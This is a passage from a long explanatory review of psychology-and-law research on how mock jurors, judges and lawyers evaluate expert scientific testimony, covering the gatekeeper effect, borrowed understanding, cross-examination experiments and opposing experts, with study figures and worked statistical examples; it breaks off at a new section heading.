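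Jurors presumably want to reach a fair verdict, so in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) studied their ability to do so rather than their motivation. They showed 54 mock jurors a one-hour video of a trial in which a man claimed that exposure to PCBs at work had given him cancer. Each side called one scientist. The plaintiff's expert had either highly prestigious or more modest credentials and testified in either plain or technical language. He said in the plain version that PCBs had caused liver disease in several kinds of animals, and in the technical version he spoke of "hepatomegaly, hepatomegalocytosis and lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology confirmed that the two versions conveyed equivalent information.

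The expert with better credentials was more persuasive when the testimony was technical, but his credentials had little effect when it was plain. The two models predict this, since jurors who couldn't follow the argument had to rely on something else. According to the NSF, the US science agency that funded a larger project led by Cooper, an expert's pay also influences jurors, and both pay and credentials matter more when testimony is complex.

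The 1996 experiment had only 12 to 16 jurors per version, though, so it would reliably detect an effect of credentials only if the effect was larger than one standard deviation. Credentials could have mattered a fair amount in the plain version without the researchers noticing. Cooper and colleagues concluded that jurors who heard plain testimony relied mainly on its content, but the content was the same in every version, so the experiment can't show whether better science would have persuaded those jurors more than worse science.

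Technical language is also unlikely to be the main reason people miss flaws. The testimony about the 200 children was in plain English, and most readers understood the relevant facts but seem to have lacked the knowledge to interpret them. In the two models, prior knowledge is part of ability, so missing knowledge and reliance on shortcuts are not really rival explanations. A juror who doesn't know why a confound matters can't evaluate it and may rely on a cue instead.

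Publication in a journal could be such a cue, but its effects have been inconsistent. In 1999, Kovera, McAuliff and Kellye Hebert found that mock jurors thought more highly of a published study and considered its author more trustworthy. McAuliff and Kovera did not replicate this finding in 2008. Publication also did not raise ratings in the 2010 child abuse experiment, although 92 percent of those who read that the study was published reported this correctly.

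McAuliff and Duckworth suggested several reasons. The expert said he had only just finished the unpublished study, which may have made it seem more cutting-edge. Jurors may also have used a different shortcut, such as trusting the expert because the court had let him testify. Either is possible, but the shortcut explanation becomes very hard to refute if a failed prediction about one cue can always be explained by another.

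Experts' credentials have also had inconsistent effects on jurors. In the three experiments in *The Message or the Messenger*, a DNA expert's education did not consistently influence verdicts. Jurors' satisfaction with the explanation predicted verdicts better, but the first two experiments measured satisfaction without manipulating it, so jurors may have liked the explanation because they already believed the expert. But in forensic experiments funded by the National Institute of Justice, an examiner's experience influenced jurors more than scientific testing of the method did.

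Few of the questions Arizona jurors asked were about credentials, and Shari Seidman Diamond and her colleagues took the jurors' questions as evidence of central processing, or careful thought about the content of expert testimony. This counts against the idea that jurors mostly ignore that content. But jurors can think hard about a study and still miss a flaw they've never learned to recognize.

The best evidence that motivation matters comes from the 2008 harassment experiment, in which only jurors high in need for cognition reacted to a missing control group. This fits the theory well, but people who enjoy thinking may also have learned more about research, so the result may partly reflect ability. The experiment tested only the missing control group, probably the easiest of the three flaws to recognize, and motivation may help less with confounds if jurors don't know what a confound is.

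If jurors missed flaws mainly because they lacked motivation, making them feel more responsible for evaluating the study should help them tell sound research from flawed research. Real jurors might already do better than mock jurors because they know their verdict has consequences. Plainer language should make jurors rely less on an expert's credentials, but it would help them notice a flaw only if they could recognize it once they understood the testimony.

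### When the court seems to vouch for the evidence

Jurors may also assume that a judge has already checked the science. Michael Saks, who studies law and psychology, argued in 2003 that admitting expert testimony "will seem to the jury to be some kind of endorsement", as LaRue and Caudill (2004) report in *A Non-Romantic View of Expert Testimony*.

N. J. Schweitzer and Saks tested this idea in two experiments published in 2009. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* (Hans and Saks, 2018) reports that participants evaluated expert evidence either as part of a trial or outside one. Those who believed the evidence had passed a judge's screening found it better and more persuasive than those who read it outside a trial. Schweitzer and Saks called this the gatekeeper effect. The Supreme Court meant its *Daubert* ruling partly to protect jurors from bad science, but the ruling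 may make bad science more convincing when a judge admits it.

*Can 'gatekeeper effect' bolster weak opinions?* (2009), a blog post about the research, reports that the participants were undergraduates and that whether they thought a judge had approved the evidence was a key predictor of how much they relied on it. That belief could have made the evidence more convincing, but people who already found the evidence convincing may have assumed that a judge would approve it.

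Trusting the judge would make sense if judges screened studies well. Suppose 40 of 100 studies are flawed. A judge who admits 80 percent of the sound studies and 20 percent of the flawed ones lets in 48 sound studies and 8 flawed ones, so only 14 percent of the studies jurors hear about are flawed. If the judge admits 80 percent of both kinds, the share stays at 40 percent, and jurors learn nothing about a study's quality from its admission. The experiments with judges suggest that real screening is closer to the second case, at least for the flaws they tested. In some trials, no judge has assessed the science, because nobody objected to it.

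Hans and Saks describe a case in which screening failed badly. Jurors convicted Cameron Todd Willingham of murdering his children by setting a fire, after the state's experts testified that certain "arson indicators" proved the fire was deliberate. Nobody had shown that these indicators could distinguish arson from an accident. A month after the conviction, a leading organization of fire investigators published a summary of tests showing that the indicators could not. Later courts never reconsidered the testimony, and the state executed Willingham in 2004. The jurors might have believed the experts even without the judge's apparent approval, but they would have been wrong to think the court had established that the method worked.

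The gatekeeper effect may explain why jurors are too generous to flawed studies, but it doesn't readily explain why they rate sound and flawed studies alike. If hearing a study in court raises every rating by half a point, the gap between sound and flawed studies stays the same. The gap would shrink only if jurors stopped checking the evidence because they thought the judge had already checked it, and the published summaries of the experiments don't show whether this happened. The effect also can't explain why judges miss flaws, because they evaluate the testimony before anyone has approved it.

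Telling jurors that the judge has not vouched for a study should make them more skeptical of all expert evidence. Jurors who had trusted the judge to check the study might start checking it themselves, but they would still need to know which flaws to look for.

### Borrowed understanding

People sometimes feel they understand something merely because an expert does. In 2016, Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb gave people short news reports about made-up discoveries, such as glowing rocks and triangular lightning. Participants thought they understood a discovery better when the report said scientists could explain it, although the report never gave the explanation. Sloman and Rabb called this the community-of-knowledge effect. The effect disappeared when participants learned they could not access the scientists' explanation.

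*You Understand, So I Understand* (Jones and Haga, 2025) found the same effect among 291 people who read about humming stalactites and melting rocks. A further study tested it with 396 other participants, who read about a fictional court hearing. In the hearing, a psychological expert testified about a defendant's state of mind, using an invented technique called Cognitive Intent Imaging. The account differed between participants in one sentence, which said whether the expert understood the technique's scientific basis and could explain it, but no participant received the explanation itself.

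| Participants' rating | Expert understood the technique | Expert did not |
|---|---|---|
| Own understanding of it (1 to 5) | 2.07 | 1.52 |
| Own ability to explain it (1 to 5) | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| Trust in it (1 to 5) | 2.05 | 1.55 |
| Belief that it was real (1 to 5) | 2.17 | 1.81 |
| Weight given to the testimony (0 to 100) | 47 | 32 |
| Weight given to the technique (0 to 100) | 40 | 23 |

All these differences were statistically significant. Participants also agreed with the expert's opinion more often when he understood the technique. Whether he had one year of experience or more than fifteen made no significant difference.

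Participants rated their own understanding of the technique low, at around 2 out of 5, even when the expert understood it. About 61 percent of all participants disagreed with the expert's opinion. More importantly, the comparison was with an expert who used a technique he admitted he didn't understand. It is reasonable to give such a witness less weight, and Jones and Haga acknowledge that real experts are unlikely to testify this way. A third version, in which the expert said nothing about his own understanding, would have shown whether claiming to understand the technique made him more persuasive or admitting ignorance made him less so.

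Jones and Haga also found that participants felt the expert thought more like them when he understood the technique, and this sense of similarity statistically accounted for part of the effect. They take this as support for the idea that people borrow understanding from members of their own community. But they measured perceived similarity after participants had read the testimony, and people may identify less with an expert because he doesn't understand his own methods.

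The experiment didn't compare sound and flawed science, so it can't show that borrowed understanding makes people miss flaws. Borrowed understanding could plausibly have that effect, because a juror who feels that a study makes sense has little reason to look for a problem. Something similar may happen with judges. When Shuman, Whitaker and Champagne surveyed judges in three states in 1994, nearly 80 percent said expert testimony was rarely too technical for them. In the survey of 400 state judges, very few understood falsifiability or error rates, but only a small percentage asked the interviewer what the terms meant.

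In other research, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood something after they had to explain how it worked. Asking jurors to explain a study in their own words might likewise make them less sure that they understand it, but a juror who realizes that she can't explain a study still doesn't know whether its design is flawed.

### Stories and preferred conclusions

According to Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie's story model, jurors build a running account of what happened as they listen, rather than adding up the evidence item by item. They draw on their knowledge of the world and their expectations about how stories go. Hans explains that jurors readily accept evidence that fits the story and may disregard evidence that doesn't. Scientific and statistical evidence is harder to use because its implications for the story are often unclear.

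A methodological flaw may be even harder to fit into a juror's story of what happened between the stepfather and the girl. The story can include their being alone in the house, but a research assistant knowing the prediction in a study of other children isn't part of it, even if that affects how far jurors should trust the expert. The story model could therefore explain why a juror lowers her rating of a study but keeps the same verdict. It explains the other results less well, because jurors were asked directly about the study's quality and could answer without fitting it into a story.

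If this explanation is right, a lawyer who wants a flaw to affect the verdict should connect it to the events of the case. In the stepfather's trial, the prosecutor could say that the study had no control group, so it gave jurors no reason to think the officer's questions had distorted the girl's memory.

Jurors may also engage in motivated reasoning, judging a study by whether they like its conclusion. In a 1979 experiment that Hans describes, people read detailed accounts of two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and the other finding that it does not. Supporters of the death penalty found the first study more convincing, and opponents preferred the second. After reading both, the two groups' views were further apart than before. A 1999 study found the same kind of bias among law students and state court judges, who rated social science research higher when its results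 matched their views on the death penalty.

General attitudes toward science may have a similar effect. Hans and her colleagues gave community members a mock trial involving mitochondrial DNA from hairs. Jurors who worried more about the dangers of science assessed the DNA evidence less accurately. The researchers had expected such jurors to be less motivated to understand the evidence, but people who understand less science may also worry about it more.

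Motivated reasoning could explain why, in the child abuse experiment, ratings of the flawed studies varied more than ratings of the sound study. Jurors who thought the stepfather was guilty had a reason to look for problems in the defense expert's study, and jurors who thought he was innocent did not. But differences in jurors' knowledge would produce the same pattern. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by measuring which side jurors favor before they hear about the study.

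### What each explanation implies for a remedy

The explanations can be tested by how a remedy changes ratings of both sound and flawed studies:

| Remedy | Expected rating of a sound study | Expected rating of a flawed study |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the rule | Unchanged | Lower |
| Increase motivation | Unchanged | Lower, if jurors already know the rule |
| Remove the judge's apparent endorsement | Lower | Lower by about the same amount |
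| Ask jurors to explain the study | Lower if they find they can't explain it | Lower for the same reason |

Only the first two remedies should directly improve sensitivity. The other two could correct misplaced trust, but they may also lead jurors to doubt good research.

Teaching the rule is the most promising remedy, because the evidence that jurors lack knowledge is stronger than the evidence for the other explanations. But jurors may not apply the rule to the study in front of them unless something prompts them to. Teaching could also make jurors who already favor one side more biased, if they look for confounds only in the other side's evidence. Hans cites a study in which people who knew more about science were more biased when they evaluated information about climate change.

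## Does cross-examination help?

A good cross-examination could teach jurors a rule about research and remind them to apply it to the study in front of them. For example, the lawyer can ask the expert why an interviewer shouldn't know the predicted result, and then ask whether the study's interviewer knew it. Supreme Court justices have repeatedly quoted the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, who called cross-examination "the greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth".

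In experiments, cross-examination questions about methods have helped mock jurors rate a study lower when it had no control group. They have not clearly helped with a poor measure, nonblind testing or low reliability. The result was more encouraging in an experiment with people on jury duty, who trusted a bite-mark expert less when he admitted seeing information that could have biased him. But there is little evidence overall, and the most thorough of the experiments that found no clear benefit could have detected only a large one.

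### Questions that hurt any expert

Cross-examination can damage an expert's credibility without revealing anything about the research. Austin describes a 1990 experiment by Kassin, Williams and Saunders, in which students read a rape trial. In some versions, the cross-examination of a psychological expert began with a question attacking the expert's credibility. The expert admitted the charge, denied it, or never answered because the other side objected and the lawyer withdrew the question. Students found the expert less credible in all three cases. The same kind of attack did not affect the credibility of the alleged victim.

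If a denied accusation can hurt an expert, a drop in ratings after cross-examination may be no more than a skepticism effect.

In a 2001 experiment by Krauss and Sales, an expert predicted that a defendant would be dangerous in the future. Cross-examination questions about the content and legal reliability of the testimony lowered mock jurors' estimates of the danger more than a general attack on the expert's credibility did. Jurors therefore seem to respond to substance, but Krauss and Sales did not vary the quality of the testimony, so the experiment doesn't show whether jurors would have discounted a sound prediction just as much.

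### General questions about a poor measure

In 1999, Kovera, McAuliff and Hebert had students act as jurors and hear a psychologist testify about sexual harassment. Her study had either high or low construct validity. Some students heard a cross-examination about her qualifications, and others heard a scientifically informed one about her methods.

The informed questions did not help students distinguish the good study from the poor one. The students relied on other features, such as who had taken part, and found the study less persuasive if its participants were undergraduates instead of workers. Austin treats this as a mental shortcut, but it is also reasonable, since undergraduates in a laboratory may not behave like employees in an office.

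Kovera and her colleagues suspected that their questions had been too general, because the lawyer never connected the methodological principle to the study in the case. For example, a lawyer challenging the intelligence test made up mostly of questions about classical music could ask, "Should a test measure what it claims to measure?" Any expert would say yes, and jurors would learn nothing about this test. They would learn what is wrong with it if the lawyer instead asked, "Wouldn't a bright child whose parents never play Mozart do badly on this?"

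### Different questions for different experts

A 2009 experiment by Salerno and McCauley seemed more promising. According to Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors’ judgments about opposing scientific experts* (2021), 55 college students listened to a civil trial with one high-quality and one low-quality expert, and half of them heard both experts cross-examined. Those students rated the defendant as more culpable, in line with the better expert, and found the weaker expert less credible. A statistical analysis linked the higher culpability ratings to lower ratings of the weaker expert, but not to ratings of the better one.

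Salerno and McCauley concluded that cross-examination may help jurors recognize a flawed expert. But they gave the two experts different kinds of questions:

| Expert | Research | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's | Sound | About the expert's credibility |
| Defendant's | No proper control group, too few participants, not peer reviewed | About the study's methods |

The experiment has a confound because the quality of the research and the type of question changed together. Students may have understood the flaws that the questions exposed (sensitivity), or questions about methods may make any study sound doubtful (skepticism). To tell which, the researchers needed a version in which the lawyer asked the expert with the sound study equally probing questions about methods. If the students' ratings of her had not dropped, they would have shown sensitivity.

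The experiment was also small, with about 27 students in each group, so it would reliably detect only effects of roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation or larger. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) later found that questions about methods moved individual verdicts toward the stronger expert in a trial that also included group discussion. But those questions again highlighted flaws only in the weaker expert's research.

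### The missing control group

In two experiments published in 2015, Austin and Kovera used a videotaped robbery trial and a design that could separate sensitivity from skepticism. An expert testified about the accuracy of eyewitness identifications, and his study either had a control group or did not. The lawyer either attacked his credentials or questioned him at length about his methods. In the longer questioning, the lawyer covered what makes a study sound and then asked whether this study had those features, which the 1999 questioning had not done.

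Students who heard the questions about methods rated the sound study as clearly more valid than the one without a control group. This is the best evidence that cross-examination can improve sensitivity, because lawyers asked about methods in both cases.

It is less clear whether students could spot the flaw without help, because Austin's dissertation gives two conflicting accounts. The first is that students who heard only the attack on credentials rated both studies equally highly. The second, a few lines later, is that students rated the flawed study lower even without the informed questions, which only made the difference larger. The second account fits the earlier jury experiments better, since people in those often reacted to a missing control group without help.

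If the questions mainly strengthened a reaction that students already had, they may have served more as a reminder than as a lesson. A reminder is enough for someone who vaguely senses that a study needs a comparison, but someone who has never thought about why interviewers should not know the study's prediction needs an explanation. Many of the students had also studied some psychology, so other jurors might benefit less.

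The students thought less of the flawed study, but the questioning did not change their verdicts about the robbery or their ratings of how strong the evidence in the case was.

### An expert who admits the problem

In the second experiment of their 2019 article, Chorn and Kovera tested two flaws that were harder to detect, on a more varied group. Austin, whose dissertation gives the details, based the trial on a real lawsuit against New York City's Board of Education. A boy scored 74 on an intelligence test in kindergarten, and state law allowed schools to put children who scored 75 or below in remedial classes. He stayed in them until he was 17, then moved to a training center for people with intellectual disabilities. A year later the center told him he could not continue because new tests showed he had average intelligence. He sued the board for negligence.

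Austin filmed the trial with actors and showed it to people in New York City she had recruited through Craigslist. The 192 participants in the main analysis saw a psychologist testify about the kindergarten test. In the sound version, the psychologist had tested every child in the class as a matter of routine, and the test's reliability figures ranged from 0.90 to 0.96. In the nonblind version, she had tested only children who the school district thought might need remedial classes, so she knew what result to expect. In the less reliable version, the figures ranged from 0.70 to 0.76.

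All participants heard some standard attacks. The questioner asked whether any test can really capture intelligence, how much the psychologist was charging, and whether she had ever made a mistake or lied. Two-thirds of the participants also heard questions about her methods. She explained three kinds of reliability and said whether her test's reliability was excellent or only average. In the nonblind version, she admitted that her expectations could have made the result invalid. In the other versions, she explained why this could not have happened.

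| Version | Quality of the science (1 to 7) | Psychologist's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Estimated chance that the board was negligent (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.52 | 4.93 | 53 |
| Nonblind | 4.20 | 4.51 | 63 |
| Less reliable | 4.64 | 5.18 | 52 |

The questions about methods did not significantly change any of these ratings, and they did not increase the difference in ratings between sound and flawed testing. Inattention is not a good explanation, because participants averaged 87 percent on a memory test about the trial, and about 80 percent correctly reported whether the psychologist had known what to expect.

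It also made no difference who asked the questions. For half of the participants who heard the informed version, the judge did the questioning, as in many European courts. They remembered the trial as well as the other half did and judged the science no differently. Austin had thought jurors might listen less closely to a judge, because in an earlier experiment jurors remembered more of an expert's testimony when lawyers did the questioning.

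The abstract, reprinted by Palo Alto University, calls cross-examination "an ineffective method" for teaching jurors about these problems. The reliability result only weakly supports this, because Austin describes even the lower figures as acceptable. A juror who heard that a test had average reliability and kept the same opinion of it may not have made a mistake. In her experiment with lawyers, the lower figures were somewhat worse, between 0.64 and 0.73.

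The result for nonblind testing is more troubling, but the experiment split its 192 participants among nine combinations of testing and questioning, leaving only about 21 in each. Given how widely the ratings varied, questions about methods would have had to widen the gap between sound and nonblind testing by about 1.3 points for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. In the 2010 child abuse experiment, leaving out the control group lowered ratings by only 1.08 points. Widening the gap by half a point would be useful to a lawyer, but this experiment would probably have missed an effect of that size.

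Jurors also seemed to notice something wrong with the nonblind testing, whichever questions they heard. They were significantly more likely to say that the cross-examination had damaged the psychologist's credibility when her testing was nonblind (4.23 out of 7) than when it was sound (3.48). They also thought the board more likely to have been negligent, although that difference fell just short of significance. But some may have thought it careless of the board to test only certain children, and not considered how the psychologist's expectations could affect a score.

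Verdicts did not change either, perhaps because the psychologist's testimony had little influence on them in any version of the trial. Austin showed another 40 people the trial without her testimony, and they held the board liable about as often as everyone else. This comparison is rough, because with only 40 people in that group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 24 percentage points or more.

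### Bias in a bite-mark case

Thompson and Scurich got a different result in their 2019 experiment with jurors at a county courthouse. The main prosecution witness was a forensic odontologist, a dentist who compares bite marks with suspects' teeth. In some versions of the trial, the defense lawyer got him to admit that his conclusion rested on subjective judgment. In some, he admitted seeing potentially biasing information that was irrelevant to the comparison. Either admission made jurors trust him less and made them less likely to convict, compared with a trial in which the lawyers raised neither issue.

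Unsigned notes on the article, Knowt's *Study Notes*, give more detail, though some of their statistics look garbled and are best treated as approximate. The experiment had 225 participants, recruited from the room where people on jury duty wait. They read about a man who had bitten a bar owner during an attempt at extortion. A note in a phone log described the suspect as a gang member who kept escaping punishment and said that the lead detective wanted to connect him to the bite. There were four versions of what happened to the note:

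- The laboratory kept it from the expert, so he was blind to it.
- He saw it but said he had ignored it.
- He saw it and took it into account, saying that a scientist should consider "the big picture".
- Nobody at the trial mentioned it.

An expert who takes such a note into account may sound thorough, but his match is then no longer independent of the other evidence, so jurors may count the same information twice.

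On a 7-point scale, the blinded expert scored about 0.6 points higher for credibility than the one who ignored the note and about 0.7 points higher than the one who used it. He also scored about 0.6 points higher than the expert in the version where nobody mentioned the note. Blinding therefore seems to have raised his credibility as well as protecting it from questions about the note, perhaps because the prosecutor could tell jurors that he hadn't known whose teeth he was comparing.

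The lawyers discussed the note in all three versions, and jurors still trusted the expert more when he had not seen it. This is good evidence that jurors were sensitive to the problem, but it doesn't show that cross-examination explained it to them. Jurors learned about the note only because the lawyers brought it up, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted if the expert had mentioned it himself without being questioned about it.

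The evidence on subjectivity is harder to interpret. In half the versions, the lawyer asked ten extra questions, and the expert conceded that one measurement of the bite differed from the suspect's teeth by four millimeters and that his field had no formal rules for declaring a match. He also said yes when the lawyer asked, "So it's a match because you say it's a match?" These questions lowered his credibility mainly in the version where nobody mentioned the note. No version used an objective method, so jurors might have reacted the same way to ten hostile questions about a much better technique.

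According to the notes, jurors who did not hear the ten questions were also more than nine times as likely to convict. That figure is a ratio of odds, and it probably applies only to the version in which nobody mentioned the note. If 30 percent of jurors convicted after hearing the questions, the odds would be 3 to 7. Nine times those odds is 27 to 7, or a conviction rate of about 79 percent. That is still a very large effect, but because the experiment was small, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.6 to 32.

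Kukucka and Famulegun (2024), in *“Not Scientific” to Whom?*, read the experiment less favorably, citing it for the claim that jurors are poor at recognizing and discounting biased forensic testimony. The experiment does not seem to support the claim about discounting, because the jurors did discount the testimony after the expert's admission. They might not have suspected a problem on their own, but the experiment did not test this.

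### Why did bias matter in one trial and not the other?

The two results may conflict less than they seem. In the intelligence-test trial, participants rated the psychologist 0.42 points less trustworthy when her testing was nonblind. Given the size of the experiment, the true difference could plausibly be from slightly below zero to about 0.9 points. The differences of 0.6 and 0.7 in the bite-mark trial fall well within that range, although the two scales aren't identical. Jurors may have reacted to bias about equally in both trials, even though only one experiment produced a statistically significant result.

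If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the bias was more concrete in the bite-mark case. It is easy to imagine how reading about a gang member escaping justice could sway a dentist's judgment of an unclear mark on someone's skin. It is harder to see how a school's suspicion could lower a child's test score. The psychologist might accept fewer borderline answers or give less encouragement, but nobody in the trial described her doing either. Thompson and Scurich contrasted their jurors, who appreciated the danger of knowing a suspect's criminal history, with those in the 2009 harassment experiment, who did not react clearly to a nonblind interviewer.

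The method also matters, because research on forensic examiners suggests that irrelevant information has more influence when the evidence is ambiguous. Comparing a bite mark with someone's teeth leaves a lot to the examiner's judgment, while a standardized intelligence test has rules for scoring. A juror would therefore be right to discount the bite-mark comparison more heavily than the test score.

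The bite-mark jurors also faced higher stakes. They had to be sure beyond a reasonable doubt before sending a defendant to prison, and the match was the key evidence against him. Jurors in the negligence case only had to decide whether negligence was more likely than not, and they had five other witnesses to consider. These differences could explain why verdicts changed in only one of the trials, but not why jurors would judge the quality of the science differently.

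The size of the admitted bias seems less important. The psychologist conceded only that her expectations could have affected the result, whereas in one version the bite-mark expert said he had used the note. But jurors apparently became suspicious even without such an admission. They trusted the expert who claimed to have ignored the note less than the blind expert, and rated him not much higher than the expert who had used it.

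An experiment could test these explanations by varying how concretely jurors hear about an expert's bias within the same case. In the intelligence-test trial, for example, some jurors could hear that the school had sent the psychologist a list of names, while others could hear that a teacher had told her, "This one is hopeless, and we need him out of my class." If the second version lowered the ratings much more, concreteness would be a better explanation than the type of case.

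### Could better questions have worked?

Chorn and Kovera accept that their cross-examination may have been poor. But they point out that the expert explained the relevant concepts, applied them to her own test and admitted the problem. They write, "It is unclear what else could be incorporated during cross-examination". This is a good reply to the objection that the lawyer should have pressed harder. Real experts seldom concede so much, and without such an admission a lawyer has less to show jurors.

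It is a weaker reply to someone who thinks the lawyer should have asked different questions. The psychologist called her test's reliability "average", but jurors had to work out for themselves what that meant for the boy. A standard formula gives the likely error in a score:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

Intelligence tests usually have a standard deviation of 15. For a reliability of 0.93, the middle of the higher range, the standard error is about 4 points. For 0.73, the middle of the lower range, it is nearly 8. Doubling these figures gives a rough 95 percent margin around the boy's score of 74:

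| Reliability | Likely range around a score of 74 |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | 66 to 82 |
| 0.73 | 58 to 90 |

The legal limit was 75, so a lawyer could have asked, "If you had tested him again, might he have scored 80?" The psychologist would have had to say yes even if she had used the more reliable test. Jurors could understand that answer without knowing what a reliability coefficient is, and it bears directly on whether the board should have relied on a single score. Because the question would cast doubt on both versions of the test, a researcher would have to check whether jurors also noticed how much wider the second range is.

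The other questions in the intelligence-test trial may also have made the important ones harder to notice. In one cross-examination, jurors heard about the psychologist's fee, her past mistakes, three kinds of reliability and her expectations. In their arguments, the bite-mark lawyers returned to bias, where the defense could explain why it mattered and the prosecution had to answer. Austin varied only the questioning. A shorter cross-examination about one flaw, followed by a closing argument that used the expert's admission, would be a fairer test of what a skilled lawyer can do.

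Specific questions can also hurt the side that asks them. In Thompson and Scurich's study, the defense lawyer had to let jurors hear the defendant described as a gang member to show that the bite-mark expert might be biased. The jurors still became less likely to convict, but a lawyer with a weaker point might reasonably decide not to raise it.

### Lawyers have to find the flaw first

The lawyers in these trials knew what to ask because researchers had written their questions. Lawyers in real trials have to notice the flaw themselves. Austin asked 95 lawyers to read a summary of the intelligence-test case, imagine that they represented the boy, and write five questions for the psychologist. She did not mention research methods at first. Ninety of them wrote questions:

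| Version of the testing | Lawyers | Asked about the psychologist's expectations | Asked about the reliability of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 29 | 2 (7%) | 10 (34%) |
| Nonblind | 29 | 10 (34%) | 4 (14%) |
| Less reliable | 32 | 2 (6%) | 5 (16%) |

Only about a third of the lawyers who read about nonblind testing wrote a question that would expose it, but they did so far more often than the lawyers who read the other versions. Such a question is therefore more informative than a motion to exclude, which most lawyers in an earlier experiment said they would file against sound and flawed studies alike. A judge or juror who hears a lawyer ask about the psychologist's expectations has some reason to think there is a problem.

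Austin then asked for five questions that would help assess the test's validity and reliability. Only 3 of the 26 lawyers with the nonblind version asked about the psychologist's expectations this time. Lawyers who had already covered a point did not have to write a new question about it, so this doesn't mean the prompt made them worse.

The figure of one-third may be too low for real cases. The lawyers couldn't look back at the summary while writing, and they earned $30 for about half an hour's work. With more money at stake, a lawyer can hire a scientist to read the expert's report and suggest questions. But many clients can't afford one, and only 16 of the 88 lawyers who described their education had studied a scientific subject or received graduate training in research.

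The lawyers were more confident in cross-examination than these results justify. They rated its effectiveness at teaching jurors about problems with scientific evidence 5.3 out of 7. Eleven of the lawyers who would not ask the judge to exclude the psychologist said they would rather attack her in front of the jury, which is risky for a lawyer who hasn't noticed the flaw.

The lawyers had the most trouble with reliability. Those who read about the less reliable test asked about its reliability less often than those who read about the highly reliable one, and none of them asked whether the boy would get the same score twice or whether two examiners would agree. Some misunderstood the figures. One lawyer apparently subtracted a reliability of about 0.7 from 1 and wrote, "This test had nearly a 30 percent error rate, correct?" Another used the same method to claim that the highly reliable test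 had an error rate of more than 10 percent.

A test reliability of 0.7 means that about 30 percent of the variation in scores comes from measurement error, which affects everyone's score to some degree. If a lawyer asked whether 30 percent of the scores are therefore wrong, the psychologist testifying about the test could truthfully answer no, and jurors might then trust the test more than if the lawyer hadn't asked.

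## Does an opposing expert help?

An opposing expert should be better able than a lawyer to expose a bad study. Scientists who had to testify against a colleague's flawed study could say what was wrong with it, but most lawyers who read the same study could not. An expert can also explain a flaw at length, while a lawyer has to draw it out of a reluctant witness one question at a time.

In experiments, opposing experts have mostly made mock jurors trust the first expert less, whether or not the study was flawed. Jurors sometimes rated a flawed study lower than a sound one after the opposing expert criticized its methods, but their verdicts did not reflect the difference. The clearest improvement came in an experiment with students, when the opposing expert also used a flow chart.

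### A second expert in the child abuse case

Levett and Kovera's 2008 experiment used a written trial much like the stepfather's. A defense psychologist testified that misleading questions had made the children in his study less accurate. Depending on the version of the trial, the study was sound, had no control group, or had a confound because the misleading and neutral questions covered different details. The versions also differed in whether the prosecution called no expert, an expert who did not discuss the study's methods, or one who did.

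Scobie (2018) describes the third kind of testimony in *Considering Forensic Science*, a thesis on how jurors judge forensic evidence. The prosecution's expert explained why a study needs a control group and why both kinds of question should cover the same details. When the defense expert's study was sound, the prosecution's expert admitted that its design was valid.

Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert, regardless of the quality of the defense expert's study or what the prosecution's expert said about it. They also found the defense expert less credible and trustworthy. This is a skepticism effect, because jurors doubted sound and flawed research alike. Even when the prosecution's expert conceded that the study was valid, the concession did not noticeably help the defense.

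The extra convictions alone would not prove that jurors distrusted the study, since the second expert also gave the prosecution another witness. The lower ratings of the defense expert make distrust the more likely explanation. Scobie points out that no version of the trial left out the defense expert. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the second expert only offset the first expert's effect or left the defendant worse off than if neither had testified.

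Jurors who heard the criticism of the methods rated the study without a control group lower than the sound one, but the difference was only marginally significant. Austin concludes that the criticism did not help jurors with either flaw.

Real prosecutors would rarely call an expert who planned to praise the other side's study. They would look for one who could criticize it, and almost any study has limitations. Jurors in a real trial may therefore hear criticism of sound studies as well as flawed ones, which would make the two harder to tell apart than in this experiment.

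### Why disagreement makes jurors doubtful

In 2009, Levett and Kovera switched to a harassment case and tried to find out where the distrust came from, using community members eligible for jury service. The plaintiff's expert described a study of men and sexualized advertisements, much like the one McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez used. In some versions the study had a control group, and in others it didn't. The defense again called either no expert, an expert who ignored the study's methods, or an expert who explained what made the study valid or invalid.

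This time the criticism did help jurors judge the study. Those who heard it rated the sound study as more valid than the flawed one, and they thought the plaintiff's expert more competent when she had presented the sound study. But the quality of the research did not affect their verdicts or their views on whether the plaintiff had faced a hostile work environment. Jurors were more likely to favor the plaintiff when her expert was unopposed.

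The improvement in ratings also occurred only for a missing control group, a flaw many jurors mark down without help. The 2009 experiment provides no evidence that an opposing expert can teach jurors to recognize a confound.

Levett and Kovera proposed two mental shortcuts that could make jurors generally distrustful when experts disagree. Jurors may conclude that both experts are "hired guns" who say what their clients want, or they may take the disagreement as a sign that scientists in the field do not accept the research. Kovera's laboratory reports that both shortcuts help explain the skepticism effect.

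The second shortcut works as follows:

1. A second expert testifies for the other side.
2. Jurors think the first expert's research is less widely accepted among scientists.
3. They think it less likely that the plaintiff suffered harassment.

This sequence was the same regardless of the quality of the first expert's study. In her account for the Association for Psychological Science, Kovera adds that the apparent lack of acceptance led jurors to doubt both experts' information.

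Jurors can learn very little about a field's overall opinion from two experts who disagree. Suppose 190 of the 200 researchers who study a question accept a finding. A lawyer needs to hire only one of the other ten for the jury to see one scientist on each side. Jurors might then think the field is evenly split when 95 percent of its researchers agree.

The evidence that the second expert made jurors skeptical is stronger than the evidence that this happened because the research seemed less accepted. The researchers varied whether a second expert testified, but they measured how accepted the research seemed without varying it. Jurors who already doubted the plaintiff's case may have guessed that other scientists doubted the research too. A better test would be to tell some jurors how many scientists accept the finding and see whether the second expert still made them skeptical.

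Jurors can also distrust an expert without changing their decision. In a 1999 experiment that Austin describes, mock jurors in an age discrimination case found the plaintiff's expert less credible when a second expert opposed him, but they awarded about the same damages.

### Experts on eyewitness memory

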